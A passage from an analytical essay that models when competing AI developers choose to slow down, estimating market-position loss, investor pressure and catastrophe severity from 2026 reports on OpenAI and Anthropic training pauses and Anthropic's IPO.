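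The length of OpenAI's two-week pause is a poor measure of the lead it lost, because the delay was longer for its largest training run and close to zero for the products that bring in money. That run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause, while smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that many workloads involving Astra, its newest model family, would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment research, said that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

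OpenAI also said that it had "incurred great cost", but it meant the engineering work behind its new safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a monitoring system that adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. Such expenses belong to the cost of delay, *c*, not *m*, because a developer pays them whatever its rival does.

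The second, more relevant pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it did more safety and security work. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that this had come at "a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. They also complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, as NDTV Profit (2026) reports. That is the position of the developer in the payoff table that slows down alone, or at least of one that fears it is doing so.

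There is little sign of a commercial loss at the time. By 11 September, between the two pauses, OpenAI had temporarily closed its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers because heavy use of Astra was straining its computers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Reported revenue also rose. Annualised revenue was above $40 billion in mid-August, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* in The Business Times, and near $70 billion at the end of September, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. The two reports may not have measured the same thing, since together they imply a rise of up to 75% in under seven weeks.

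Even if both figures are right, they provide little evidence about *m*. OpenAI's customers in September were paying for models that it had trained before the pauses. A pause in training delays later models, so any lost sales would appear months afterward, when a rival had a newer model that OpenAI couldn't match. Nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without the pauses, either. The figures are, however, evidence against an immediate loss, in which customers leave because they hear that a developer has slowed down.

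The shortage of computing power may also keep *g*, a lone racer's gain, small, because a company that is turning away its own customers can't take in many of a rival's. If the shortage eased, a racer could more easily win customers from a developer that had slowed, and *g* would rise.

### The months when Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic's case concerns a finished model. On 21 October 2026, Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's conduct over AI legislation. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the reply, which listed nine decisions that Amodei said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. One was to limit access to Mythos, a class of models that Anthropic first had in February 2026. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models, because Anthropic wanted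 stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

This remark is closer to a number than anything OpenAI has published. If the lead was four months and Anthropic gave up half of it, it lost two months. With the other inputs of the worked example, *m* is about 5 and *g* is about 3. But "several" and "a significant chunk" leave a wide range, and four months probably overstates the delay. A company tests a new model and prepares to serve it before selling it, so Mythos would not have reached customers in February anyway.

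The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the jump in Anthropic's capability scores into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Anthropic announced Mythos two months after it released Opus 4.6, and over that time the estimated horizon rose from about 12 hours to about 87, so it doubled almost three times. At one doubling every three months, this would have taken more than eight months. The estimate is extrapolated from index scores, and it compares Mythos with Anthropic's previous model, so it does not directly measure Anthropic's lead over competitors.

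The comparison with rivals matters more for market position, and it shows a smaller lead. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who put Mythos on Epoch AI's scale and concluded that it took Anthropic from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the analysis means much. Mowshowitz thinks it does, but he prefers to compare each Claude model with earlier ones, because Claude models tend to do worse on this index than their abilities would suggest. That makes sense for judging whether progress has sped up, but a customer choosing a supplier compares Mythos with what OpenAI sells. If Naam is right, Anthropic had less of a lead to give up than Amodei implied.

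Anthropic said in October, as Constantin notes, that a competitor's model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos and four months after its general release. If Anthropic had released Mythos in February, it would have had the market for this skill to itself for longer, but the release might have led to the attacks the company was trying to prevent.

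Withholding a model also differs from slowing in the sense used for θ*. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos from February, so the company gave up sales but kept whatever help the model gave its research. A developer that stops a training run keeps selling its current products but delays its future ones. The Mythos case is therefore evidence about the value of customers gained and lost over a few months, but not about how much a developer loses by falling behind in research, which may be the larger part of *m* if AI is speeding research up.

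Anthropic's delay of Claude offers some evidence on how much of a lost market position is permanent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version by roughly six months because it was not sure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Anthropic had any public product. The delay did not shut Anthropic out of the market, and in November 2026 the company completed the largest initial public offering on record. ChatGPT may still owe part of its following to having come first, and no one can say how the two companies would compare if Claude had. The case is also subject to survivorship bias, because a developer ruined by a delay would be unlikely to give talks about it.

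### How long a lead lasts and how easily customers switch

By Epoch AI's count, the lead in AI capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Suppose having the best model raises a developer's revenue by 20% while it leads. Missing one seven-week lead would then cost the developer 2.7% of a year's revenue. For a company worth 20 times its annual revenue, that is about 0.13% of its value, far smaller than an *m* of 10.

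This calculation gives a sensible lower limit, but the actual loss could be larger for two reasons. First, it assumes that every customer won during a lead leaves when the lead ends, though some would stay. Second, the count mostly describes developers that kept racing and could expect to lead again soon. A developer that slows for half a year while three rivals continue may miss several turns in the lead in a row, and customers who would overlook one missed turn could start to treat it as having dropped out of the race.

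Amodei thinks the same closeness makes delay damaging. In November, when he announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late, he called that delay very substantial, because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half the usual gap between leader and follower.

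Amodei's estimate and Epoch AI's count are compatible. When developers are close together, a short delay is enough to lose first place and a short burst of progress is enough to win it back, so the months of lead lost and the chance of losing customers are high, but the lasting share may be low. The lasting share strongly affects the result, so frequent changes of leader are on balance evidence for a low *m*, as long as the developer that slowed can return to full speed. Acceleration weakens this argument. If AI does much of the research, a developer that falls behind also has weaker AI to help it catch up, and a gap that used to close in seven weeks might widen instead.

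Data on what customers do would help to settle the lasting share. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng, draws partly on records from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can send requests to many companies' models. The paper reports frequent turnover among the leading models and continuing demand for older ones. Both findings are mildly good news for a developer thinking of slowing, because customers who switch easily can come back, and some don't leave when a better model appears. But OpenRouter's users are unusually mobile. They can change models by editing a setting, while a hospital or bank that has built its systems around one supplier may take a year to move and would then be slow to return. Large contracts may therefore have a lower loss per month and a much higher lasting share, so a developer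 that depends on them should set its *m* higher than OpenRouter's traffic would suggest.

### What a company's own account of its costs can show

The case for a high *m* rests mostly on statements by the companies that slowed. These statements are useful even if they are wrong, because a developer chooses based on the loss it expects, and a sincere belief that the loss will be large raises its threshold. Both OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have lost ground to competitors by slowing, but both slowed anyway, which implies that they judged the loss bearable for pauses of this size.

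The statements can't establish how much the companies lost. Neither company gave an amount or a number of customers, and outsiders can't observe what would have happened without the delay. Both also had reasons to make the loss sound large. OpenAI mentioned its competitive loss while arguing for standards that would bind its rivals too, and Amodei was answering a critic who doubted Anthropic's sincerity. He also chose the nine decisions himself, and a list of sacrifices leaves out the occasions when the company chose revenue. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the claim in general terms, saying that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answers that the company sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

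Statements to investors are a partial check, because a company that misleads them risks being sued. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic warned in the prospectus it filed in October that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. This is better evidence than a post on X that Anthropic takes the loss seriously. But companies list whatever might go wrong in the risk section of a prospectus, usually without saying how likely or how large it is, so the warning supports an *m* above zero but doesn't help estimate its value.

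Outsiders can't easily check the length of a delay. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knew when its postponed training run was originally due to start, and that only Anthropic will know when it begins. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished a round of initial training and would spend the delay refining those models, as it might have done anyway. In that case, Anthropic would lose almost none of its lead, however long the announced delay. Another reader thought that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount, which would also leave Anthropic no further behind.

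Both doubts concern facts that an outsider could record in advance. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access much like an employee's. If evaluators noted each company's training schedule before any delay, they could later work out how many weeks it had lost. Estimating the value of those weeks would also require customer records, showing for example how many users left in the months after a late release and how many of them later returned.

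A developer that exaggerates its loss from slowing alone can make rivals less willing to slow down. Suppose two developers have the payoffs of the base example, and one publicly claims that it would lose 20 points of market position by slowing alone when the true figure is 10. If the rival believes this, it expects the first developer to wait longer before slowing and raises its own cutoff from 7 to about 7.8. The first developer, knowing this, does best to wait until 7.8 too. A company that overstates its loss to win support for common rules can therefore delay the voluntary slowdown it says it wants.

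## Estimating investor pressure

The base example sets investor pressure (*k*) at 4% of a developer's value. A developer making its own estimate has to separate the loss its investors impose from the business it loses to rivals, which *m* already covers. The two are easy to confuse because lost business also lowers the share price. If the shares fall by 12% after a pause, and the fall reflects only the delay (*c* = 2) and the lost market position (*m* = 10), then *k* is zero. *k* counts only the further damage done by the investors' reaction, for example when a lender refuses a loan or the company has to sell new shares cheaply.

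### Punishing a laggard or punishing any slowdown

Some investors mind only if their company falls behind, so they would accept a pause by the whole industry but move their money if their company paused alone. Others have bet on the growth of AI as a whole, perhaps by holding shares in several developers and their chip suppliers, and would sell after any slowdown.

The formula for θ* counts a penalty for falling behind once and a penalty for any slowdown twice.

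| Investors' reaction | Racing dominant below θ = | θ* | Slowing dominant above θ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 4, only if the rival races | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Loss of 4, whether or not the rival races | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| No reaction | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Reward of 4, only if the rival races | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Investors who punish any slowdown make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. At θ = 6, two developers could sustain one if investors punished only a developer that fell behind the other. If investors punished both for slowing down together, each would do better to race.

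In the last row, the reward offsets part of the lost market position, so slowing changes a developer's payoff by the same amount whatever its rival does. The range with two equilibria disappears, and each developer slows above 5 without having to guess what the other will do. A larger reward would make slowing less attractive when the rival also slows than when it doesn't, and the usual global-game argument would no longer apply.

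Most companies have investors of both kinds, so a developer needs two estimates. Suppose it loses 3 points for any slowdown and another 2 for falling behind. Pressure then adds 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 to the right side of the formula, and θ* is 8.

### New capital and compute contracts

A low share price hurts a company mainly when it has to sell shares. Suppose a developer worth 100 needs to raise 10, and investors' reaction to a pause has pushed its market value down to 80. The new investors get 10/90, or 11.1%, of a company worth 110 after the sale. The existing owners' shares are then worth 97.8, a loss of 2.2. Raising 20 on the same terms would cost them 4, and a developer that needed no money would lose nothing this way.

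Anthropic was in a strong financial position in late 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before it listed. Anthropic then closed its offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), along with a private placement of $26 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Excluding shares sold by existing holders, the two sales raised roughly $118 billion before fees. A company with that much cash could pause for months without asking investors for more, so its *k* should be lower than that of a developer that depends on its next funding round.

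Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $70 billion on computing power over the next twelve months and more than $450 billion by 2030, with a further $450 billion due by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The cash covers the twelve-month commitments more than three times over, but only about half of those due by 2030. Anthropic would have to find the rest from revenue or new capital.

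A developer owes its contract payments whether it slows or races, so they do not enter *k* directly, but they make a loss of revenue more dangerous. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, that many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and that the company warned slower growth could strain its liquidity and increase the risk of default. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. With 10% less revenue and the same costs, the loss would have been about $2.3 billion.

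The cost of delay, *c*, includes computers left idle by a pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI, a rival, about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity arrives in December. Six weeks of payments would total about $4.3 billion, or 0.4% of a company worth $1.1 trillion. This overstates the waste, since Anthropic could use the machines to serve customers or do safety research.

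Lenders can also put pressure on a developer through its suppliers. The Business Times notes that Anthropic told investors some of its computing providers rely on outside financing, and that capacity might arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all if that financing became unavailable. A joint slowdown could make lenders doubt the demand for data centres everywhere, so a developer should probably count this part of *k* twice.

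### Staff equity and control of the company

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a lower share price amounts to a pay cut. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees held options to buy 1.77 billion shares at an average of $2.91, and 1.07 billion unearned stock units. A 20% fall from the $83 IPO price would leave the options very valuable but cut the value of the unearned units by almost $18 billion. Anthropic might then have to raise pay to keep people. If staff leave for a rival anyway, that loss is part of *m*.

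A slowdown can also help with recruitment. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some of them arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. A company whose staff care about safety may lose more of them by racing than by slowing down.

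Shareholders can also try to replace the managers or sue the directors, but Anthropic's structure leaves little room for either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. The company's directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

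Outside investors therefore can't vote the managers out over a pause, and the directors' duty to weigh both safety and profit would help them defend against a lawsuit accusing them of putting safety first. These arrangements allow a slowdown but don't require one. thezvi thinks the prospectus makes clear that Anthropic will not unilaterally limit the pace of its development, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. Business Today estimated that each of the seven founders would keep shares worth more than $18 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each of them more than $1.8 billion on paper. The founders who would bear that loss also decide whether to slow down, although the loss isn't part of the company's payoff.

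OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would not list its shares that year because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). This suggests that he expected pressure from public shareholders to raise *k*, though a company may have several reasons to postpone a listing. A private developer also depends on investors, and it may have to ask them for money more often than a public one.

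The following example adds up these channels for a developer that slows alone. The inputs are illustrative.

| Channel | Assumption | Points of *k* |
|---|---|---|
| New capital | It raises 10% of its value at a price 20% too low | 2.2 |
| Compute contracts | The chance of a default that destroys half its value rises by two percentage points | 1.0 |
| Staff equity | Unearned shares worth 8% of the company lose 20%, and it makes good half of the loss | 0.8 |
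| Control of the company | Investors can't remove the managers | 0 |

The total is 4, as in the base example. If new capital were equally expensive during a joint slowdown, those 2.2 points would count twice and θ* would rise from 7 to 7.55.

### Anthropic's training delay and its share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed at $97.17 that day. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any specific incident, and said it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The shares rose $14.57 (15.9%) on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45.

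The base example shows that the 15.9% rise in the company's shares can't be a direct measure of *k*. If investors expected the delay and the lost market position to cost 12%, the reward for slowing down would have to be about 28 points to produce that rise. The formula would then put θ* at −1, below the level at which AI provides no speed-up at all. Most of the rise must have had some cause other than investors rewarding the company for slowing down.

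The delay was apparently public before the essay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay the essay describes. If it is, anyone who bought shares at the listing could already have known about it, and the price on 27 November already reflected whatever investors thought it would cost. The essay added the length of the delay and the possibility of an extension.

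Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, because funds that copy an index must hold the companies in it. According to Asianet Newsable, the index company MSCI had said that it would add Anthropic to its Global Standard Indexes as of the close on 30 November. But investors had known about the addition for more than a week and could have bought earlier, which weakens this explanation. Joining an index also does not always raise a share price. SpaceX shares fell by almost 7% when the company entered the Nasdaq-100 in July, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

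The timing fits index buying somewhat better than it fits the essay. *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the shares were already up more than 3% in premarket trading at 13:53 UTC. Axios first reported the essay fourteen minutes later, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), though some traders may have seen it sooner. Nolan puts the rise at the opening at about 7%, so more than half of the day's gain came later, when investors had already had time to read the news but before index funds had to hold the shares at the close.

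Large moves were also common for this stock. It fell below its $83 issue price on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day. EconoTimes reports that it then rose by about 11% on Friday 27 November, before the announcement. On 3 December it rose another 8.3% to $121.04. An effect of 4 points in either direction would be undetectable among swings of that size.

Investors had other news to consider as well. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed this and that some experts doubted it. On the same day, OpenAI asked every frontier developer to commit to never building superintelligence that people could not control. An investor who took that seriously might have expected other developers to slow down along with Anthropic. Amodei's essay also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before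 using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and would move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Tech Trenches's conclusion that the market did not see six weeks as a cost. A penalty of 20% or 30% for any talk of slowing down would probably have shown up even on a day like this one, so a very large *k* looks unlikely for a company with plenty of cash whose current products are still arriving on schedule. But investors might have marked the stock down 4 points for the delay in October, or might do so later if a rival releases a better model.

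Investors also have a reason to reward caution. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious accident at any frontier developer could hurt its business by bringing a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Shareholders who believe this should value a pause that makes an accident less likely. They would value a joint pause more, because one company's restraint does not prevent accidents at other companies.

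### The calls for a slower pace on 12 September

Statements by several companies at once are better evidence about investors who dislike any slowdown, because no single company would fall behind. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. in New York. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., by Berkowitz's account. Stock markets were closed until Monday, so investors reacted to all four statements together.

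The investment manager Invesco expected investors to sell shares in the suppliers: large cloud companies, smaller firms that rent out AI computers, and makers of networking, cooling and power equipment. Software companies might gain, since slower AI progress would threaten them less. Invesco thought the effect would be brief, perhaps a few weeks, because customers would keep adopting existing models and neither the US president nor China seemed likely to accept a slowdown. It also doubted that the developers meant what they said. Anthropic had not changed its plans to spend nearly $520 billion on infrastructure, and by November its commitments were close to $900 billion.

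Invesco's view is a forecast and includes no measured price changes. Even accurate measurements would have been hard to interpret, because investors were judging a proposal, not an actual pause. If they believed a joint slowdown would reduce a company's value by 4% but gave it only a one-in-four chance, the shares would fall by 1%. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares at the time. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, was listed, but most of its revenue comes from other businesses.

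Anthropic's share sale offers a little more evidence. Two months after calling for a slower industry, the company priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and investors ordered about six times as many as were available, as Freedom Bunker notes. That price was 41% above what investors had paid in May. The call for restraint clearly did not shut the company out of the capital markets. It may still have lowered the valuation, which at about $1.5 trillion was a quarter below the $2 trillion that people had talked about in early October. But chip and cloud shares had also fallen in the meantime, so nobody can attribute the gap to the essay.

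Buyers in that sale chose to invest in a company that had told them about the danger. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investors who accept those terms may react more calmly to a pause than shareholders of a company that has never mentioned one.

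### What a sound event study would need

Economists measure reactions like these with an *event study*, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would probably have had anyway. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return beyond that. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, often of 100 trading days or more, but Anthropic had traded on only six days before 30 November. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) applies the method to the release of ChatGPT. A single delay at a newly listed company would not be enough for a similar study of pauses.

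A study of Anthropic's stock would need many announcements. If its daily return has a standard deviation of 8%, which seems plausible for the first weeks of trading, it would take about 16 comparable announcements to estimate the average abnormal return with a 95% margin of error of 4 points. For a stable stock with a standard deviation of 2%, a single announcement would give the same precision, so the established listed companies are better subjects. However, AI is a smaller part of their business, which makes the effect smaller too.

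The researchers would also have to know when investors first learned of each pause. For Anthropic, the relevant date may be 26 October, when it filed the prospectus but had no share price to study. Prediction markets are a possible substitute. According to thezvi, they marked Anthropic down by about 4% that autumn because of disappointing third-quarter revenue, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of the delay. Extending the window after 30 November would add other events. Up to 303 million previously restricted securities could come up for sale on 15 December, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic was due to join FTSE indexes and the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) dates the Nasdaq announcement to 3 December, the day of the 8.3% rise.

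Separating the two kinds of pressure requires announcements of both joint and lone pauses. Share price reactions to joint pauses would show how investors treat any slowdown, while reactions to lone pauses would show that effect plus the penalty for falling behind. Rivals' share prices would help separate the two effects. If they rise when one developer pauses, investors expect rivals to take its customers. If they fall, investors probably expect the slowdown to spread.

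Even a clean abnormal return would combine *c*, *m* and *k* with the value investors put on a lower risk of disaster. To isolate *k*, the study would need to examine the company's later financing, including the interest on its debt, the terms of its next share sale and the pay it had to offer staff. Delays unrelated to safety would be a useful comparison. If a training run started six weeks late because chips had not arrived, the fall in the share price would measure how much investors penalize lost time alone.

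Companies also choose when to announce a pause. Anthropic announced one eleven days after its listing, when it had little need for new money. A developer that expects an angry reaction may never announce one, so the observed cases will tend to understate *k*. The September pause at OpenAI may instead overstate it, because that pause followed safety incidents that could have worried investors by themselves.

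Without waiting for such a study, a developer can ask its largest shareholders and lenders how they would respond to a lone pause and to a joint one. It can also negotiate loan terms that allow for a safety pause. In the worked example, terms that removed the extra risk of default would lower *k* from 4 to 3 and θ* from 7 to 6.75. If rivals knew about those terms, their thresholds would fall a little too.

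## Estimating catastrophe severity

Slowing down means losing customers and facing impatient investors, while racing carries an expected loss from catastrophe. In the base example, two developers slow once that loss, *p*₂·*D*, exceeds 24 points. To work out its own figure, a developer has to estimate how bad a catastrophe would be (*D*), how likely one is if everybody races (*p*₂), and how much of that risk remains if it holds back alone (*p*₁). Defensible values of *D* differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

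### Shared harm and private harm

A worse catastrophe lowers the threshold by raising the joint gain. It leaves the payoff gap at 22, because a developer who slows down alone also suffers any catastrophe the racer causes. At θ = 7, each developer in a joint race loses an expected 48 points to catastrophe if *D* is 200 and 12 if it is 50.

Harm that falls only on the developer that races shrinks the gap. Suppose racing brings an expected loss of 3 points from lawsuits, fines or accidents inside the developer's own systems.

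| | Racing dominant below θ = | θ* | Slowing dominant above θ = | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 50 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| *D* = 100 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 22 |
| *D* = 200 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 22 |
| *D* = 100, plus a loss of 3 for any racer | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 19 |

The formula counts the 3-point private loss twice, as it would a fine on any developer that races. Reaching the same threshold of 5.5 through shared harm would require raising *D* from 100 to 133, which adds 6 points to the expected loss from a joint race. The shared loss must be twice as large because a developer that slows avoids all of a private loss but on average only half of a shared one. With several rivals, it avoids less than half.

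Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a race comes from this sharing of harm and how much comes from the prize for winning. In the model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, from the point when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories cover this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The split between the two causes depends on which one Gan removes first, but averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk. If racing instead carries a 25% risk, the prize accounts for 44%, and the sharing of harm becomes the larger cause.

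Tan compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In Tan's standoff, a country that holds back survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. A developer that holds back gets no such protection from a rival's AI. Tan would therefore use legal liability to make the harm a private loss, and calculates that a liability of 2*D* would stop developers from deploying when they expect to lose by deploying. In the base example that is 200, twice the developer's entire value, and no court can collect more than a company has. Tan accepts that nobody could enforce a judgment after an existential disaster, but argues that the prospect of liability would still deter developers beforehand because the same alignment failures cause both small and large disasters. A regulator could avoid the collection problem by charging for the risk in advance, through a fee or compulsory insurance,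 which would enter the table as a private loss.

### Whose loss counts

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If a company considers only its shareholders' stake in it, *D* therefore can't exceed 100, however much other people are harmed. *D* is lower if the company would survive, so a disaster that killed thousands of people and halved the developer's value would have a *D* of 50. Shareholders who also hold shares across the rest of the stock market have more to lose, so a large index fund might reasonably want a higher *D* than the founders do.

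The laboratories' own stakes alone can justify a long joint slowdown. Gan counts only these stakes and finds that the laboratories would together do best by slowing down for 69 months, cutting the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 0.06%.

A company's leaders may also care about everyone else. A leader can find the *D* that reflects this concern by asking what percentage of the company's value they would give up to lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, then multiplying that percentage by 100. Someone who would give up 5% has a *D* of 500 and a threshold of 2.2. They would have to be willing to give up 7.5% for the threshold to fall to 1.8, the acceleration that METR's estimate implies for Anthropic.

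Past decisions can be used to check such answers. If a company's leaders chose a delay that cost 2% of its value and believed it removed half a percentage point of risk, their *D* was at least 400, unless the delay brought other benefits. Staff concern is counted differently, because employees who would resign if their company raced impose a private loss on it, and that loss counts twice.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits. They note that if firms also counted some of the harm to society, a safe pace would be easier to sustain and two firms would race forever under fewer conditions.

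Society's loss from a catastrophe would be far larger than any company's. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of average output. Losing all of about 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, some 2,270 times the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Jones also makes a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. With output at about $30 trillion a year, scaling that up to certain death gives a loss of $400 trillion, about 270 times the company's value.

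| Whose loss | *D* | θ* |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, if the company would keep half its value | 50 | 13 |
| Shareholders, if the company would be worthless | 100 | 7 |
| A leader who would give up 5% of the company per point of risk | 500 | 2.2 |
| US residents, at the rate implied by pandemic spending | 27,000 | 1.02 |
| US residents, at $10 million per life | 227,000 | 1.003 |

The last two rows show when a company would slow if it bore society's loss but kept its own costs of slowing. They don't show the best policy for society, because society would care little about which company wins customers and a great deal about delayed medicines and slower growth. Economists disagree about how much those delays matter. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Jones, in which explosive growth from AI outweighs its existential risk only if people go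 on valuing extra consumption strongly as they get richer (near-logarithmic utility) or expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quantifies a similar trade-off for a hypothetical planner who acts for everyone and expects AI to raise economic growth to 30% a year. ("p(doom)" is slang for the chance that AI destroys humanity.) Even with that growth, the planner accepts a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%, a level that racing reaches at θ = 1.07 in the base example. This planner is choosing whether to develop AI at all, whereas a slowdown only postpones the benefits. A planner deciding on a pause should therefore tolerate even less risk, as long as the pause removes it.

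The amount worth spending on safety varies just as widely. In most of Jones's scenarios it is at least 1% of national output a year. The newsletter post *preventing the terminator scenario*, drawing on the same work, gives 5.9% if the spending removes only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. Counting all future generations would raise *D* almost without limit. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reject this approach as a guide for democratic governments because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. The table supports their view to the extent that the threshold is within a few hundredths of 1 even without counting future people.

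### How likely a catastrophe is

Estimates of the probability also vary. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers published in 2025 with medians of 5 to 10%, and a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, gives 75% for development at full speed. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort.

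The estimates differ partly because only some of them assume a particular scenario. A survey respondent who says 10% has allowed for the chance that companies slow down, that governments step in, or that very capable AI doesn't arrive. The 75% figures assume a fast takeoff. For *p*₂, a developer needs the risk given that everybody races, so a survey median is probably too low.

None of the estimates comes with an acceleration level attached. If each describes the risk of a joint race at θ = 7, and the risk rises in proportion to θ − 1 as in the base example, the thresholds are:

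| Chance of catastrophe if both race at θ = 7 | θ* with *D* = 100 | θ* with *D* = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.8 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 1.4 |

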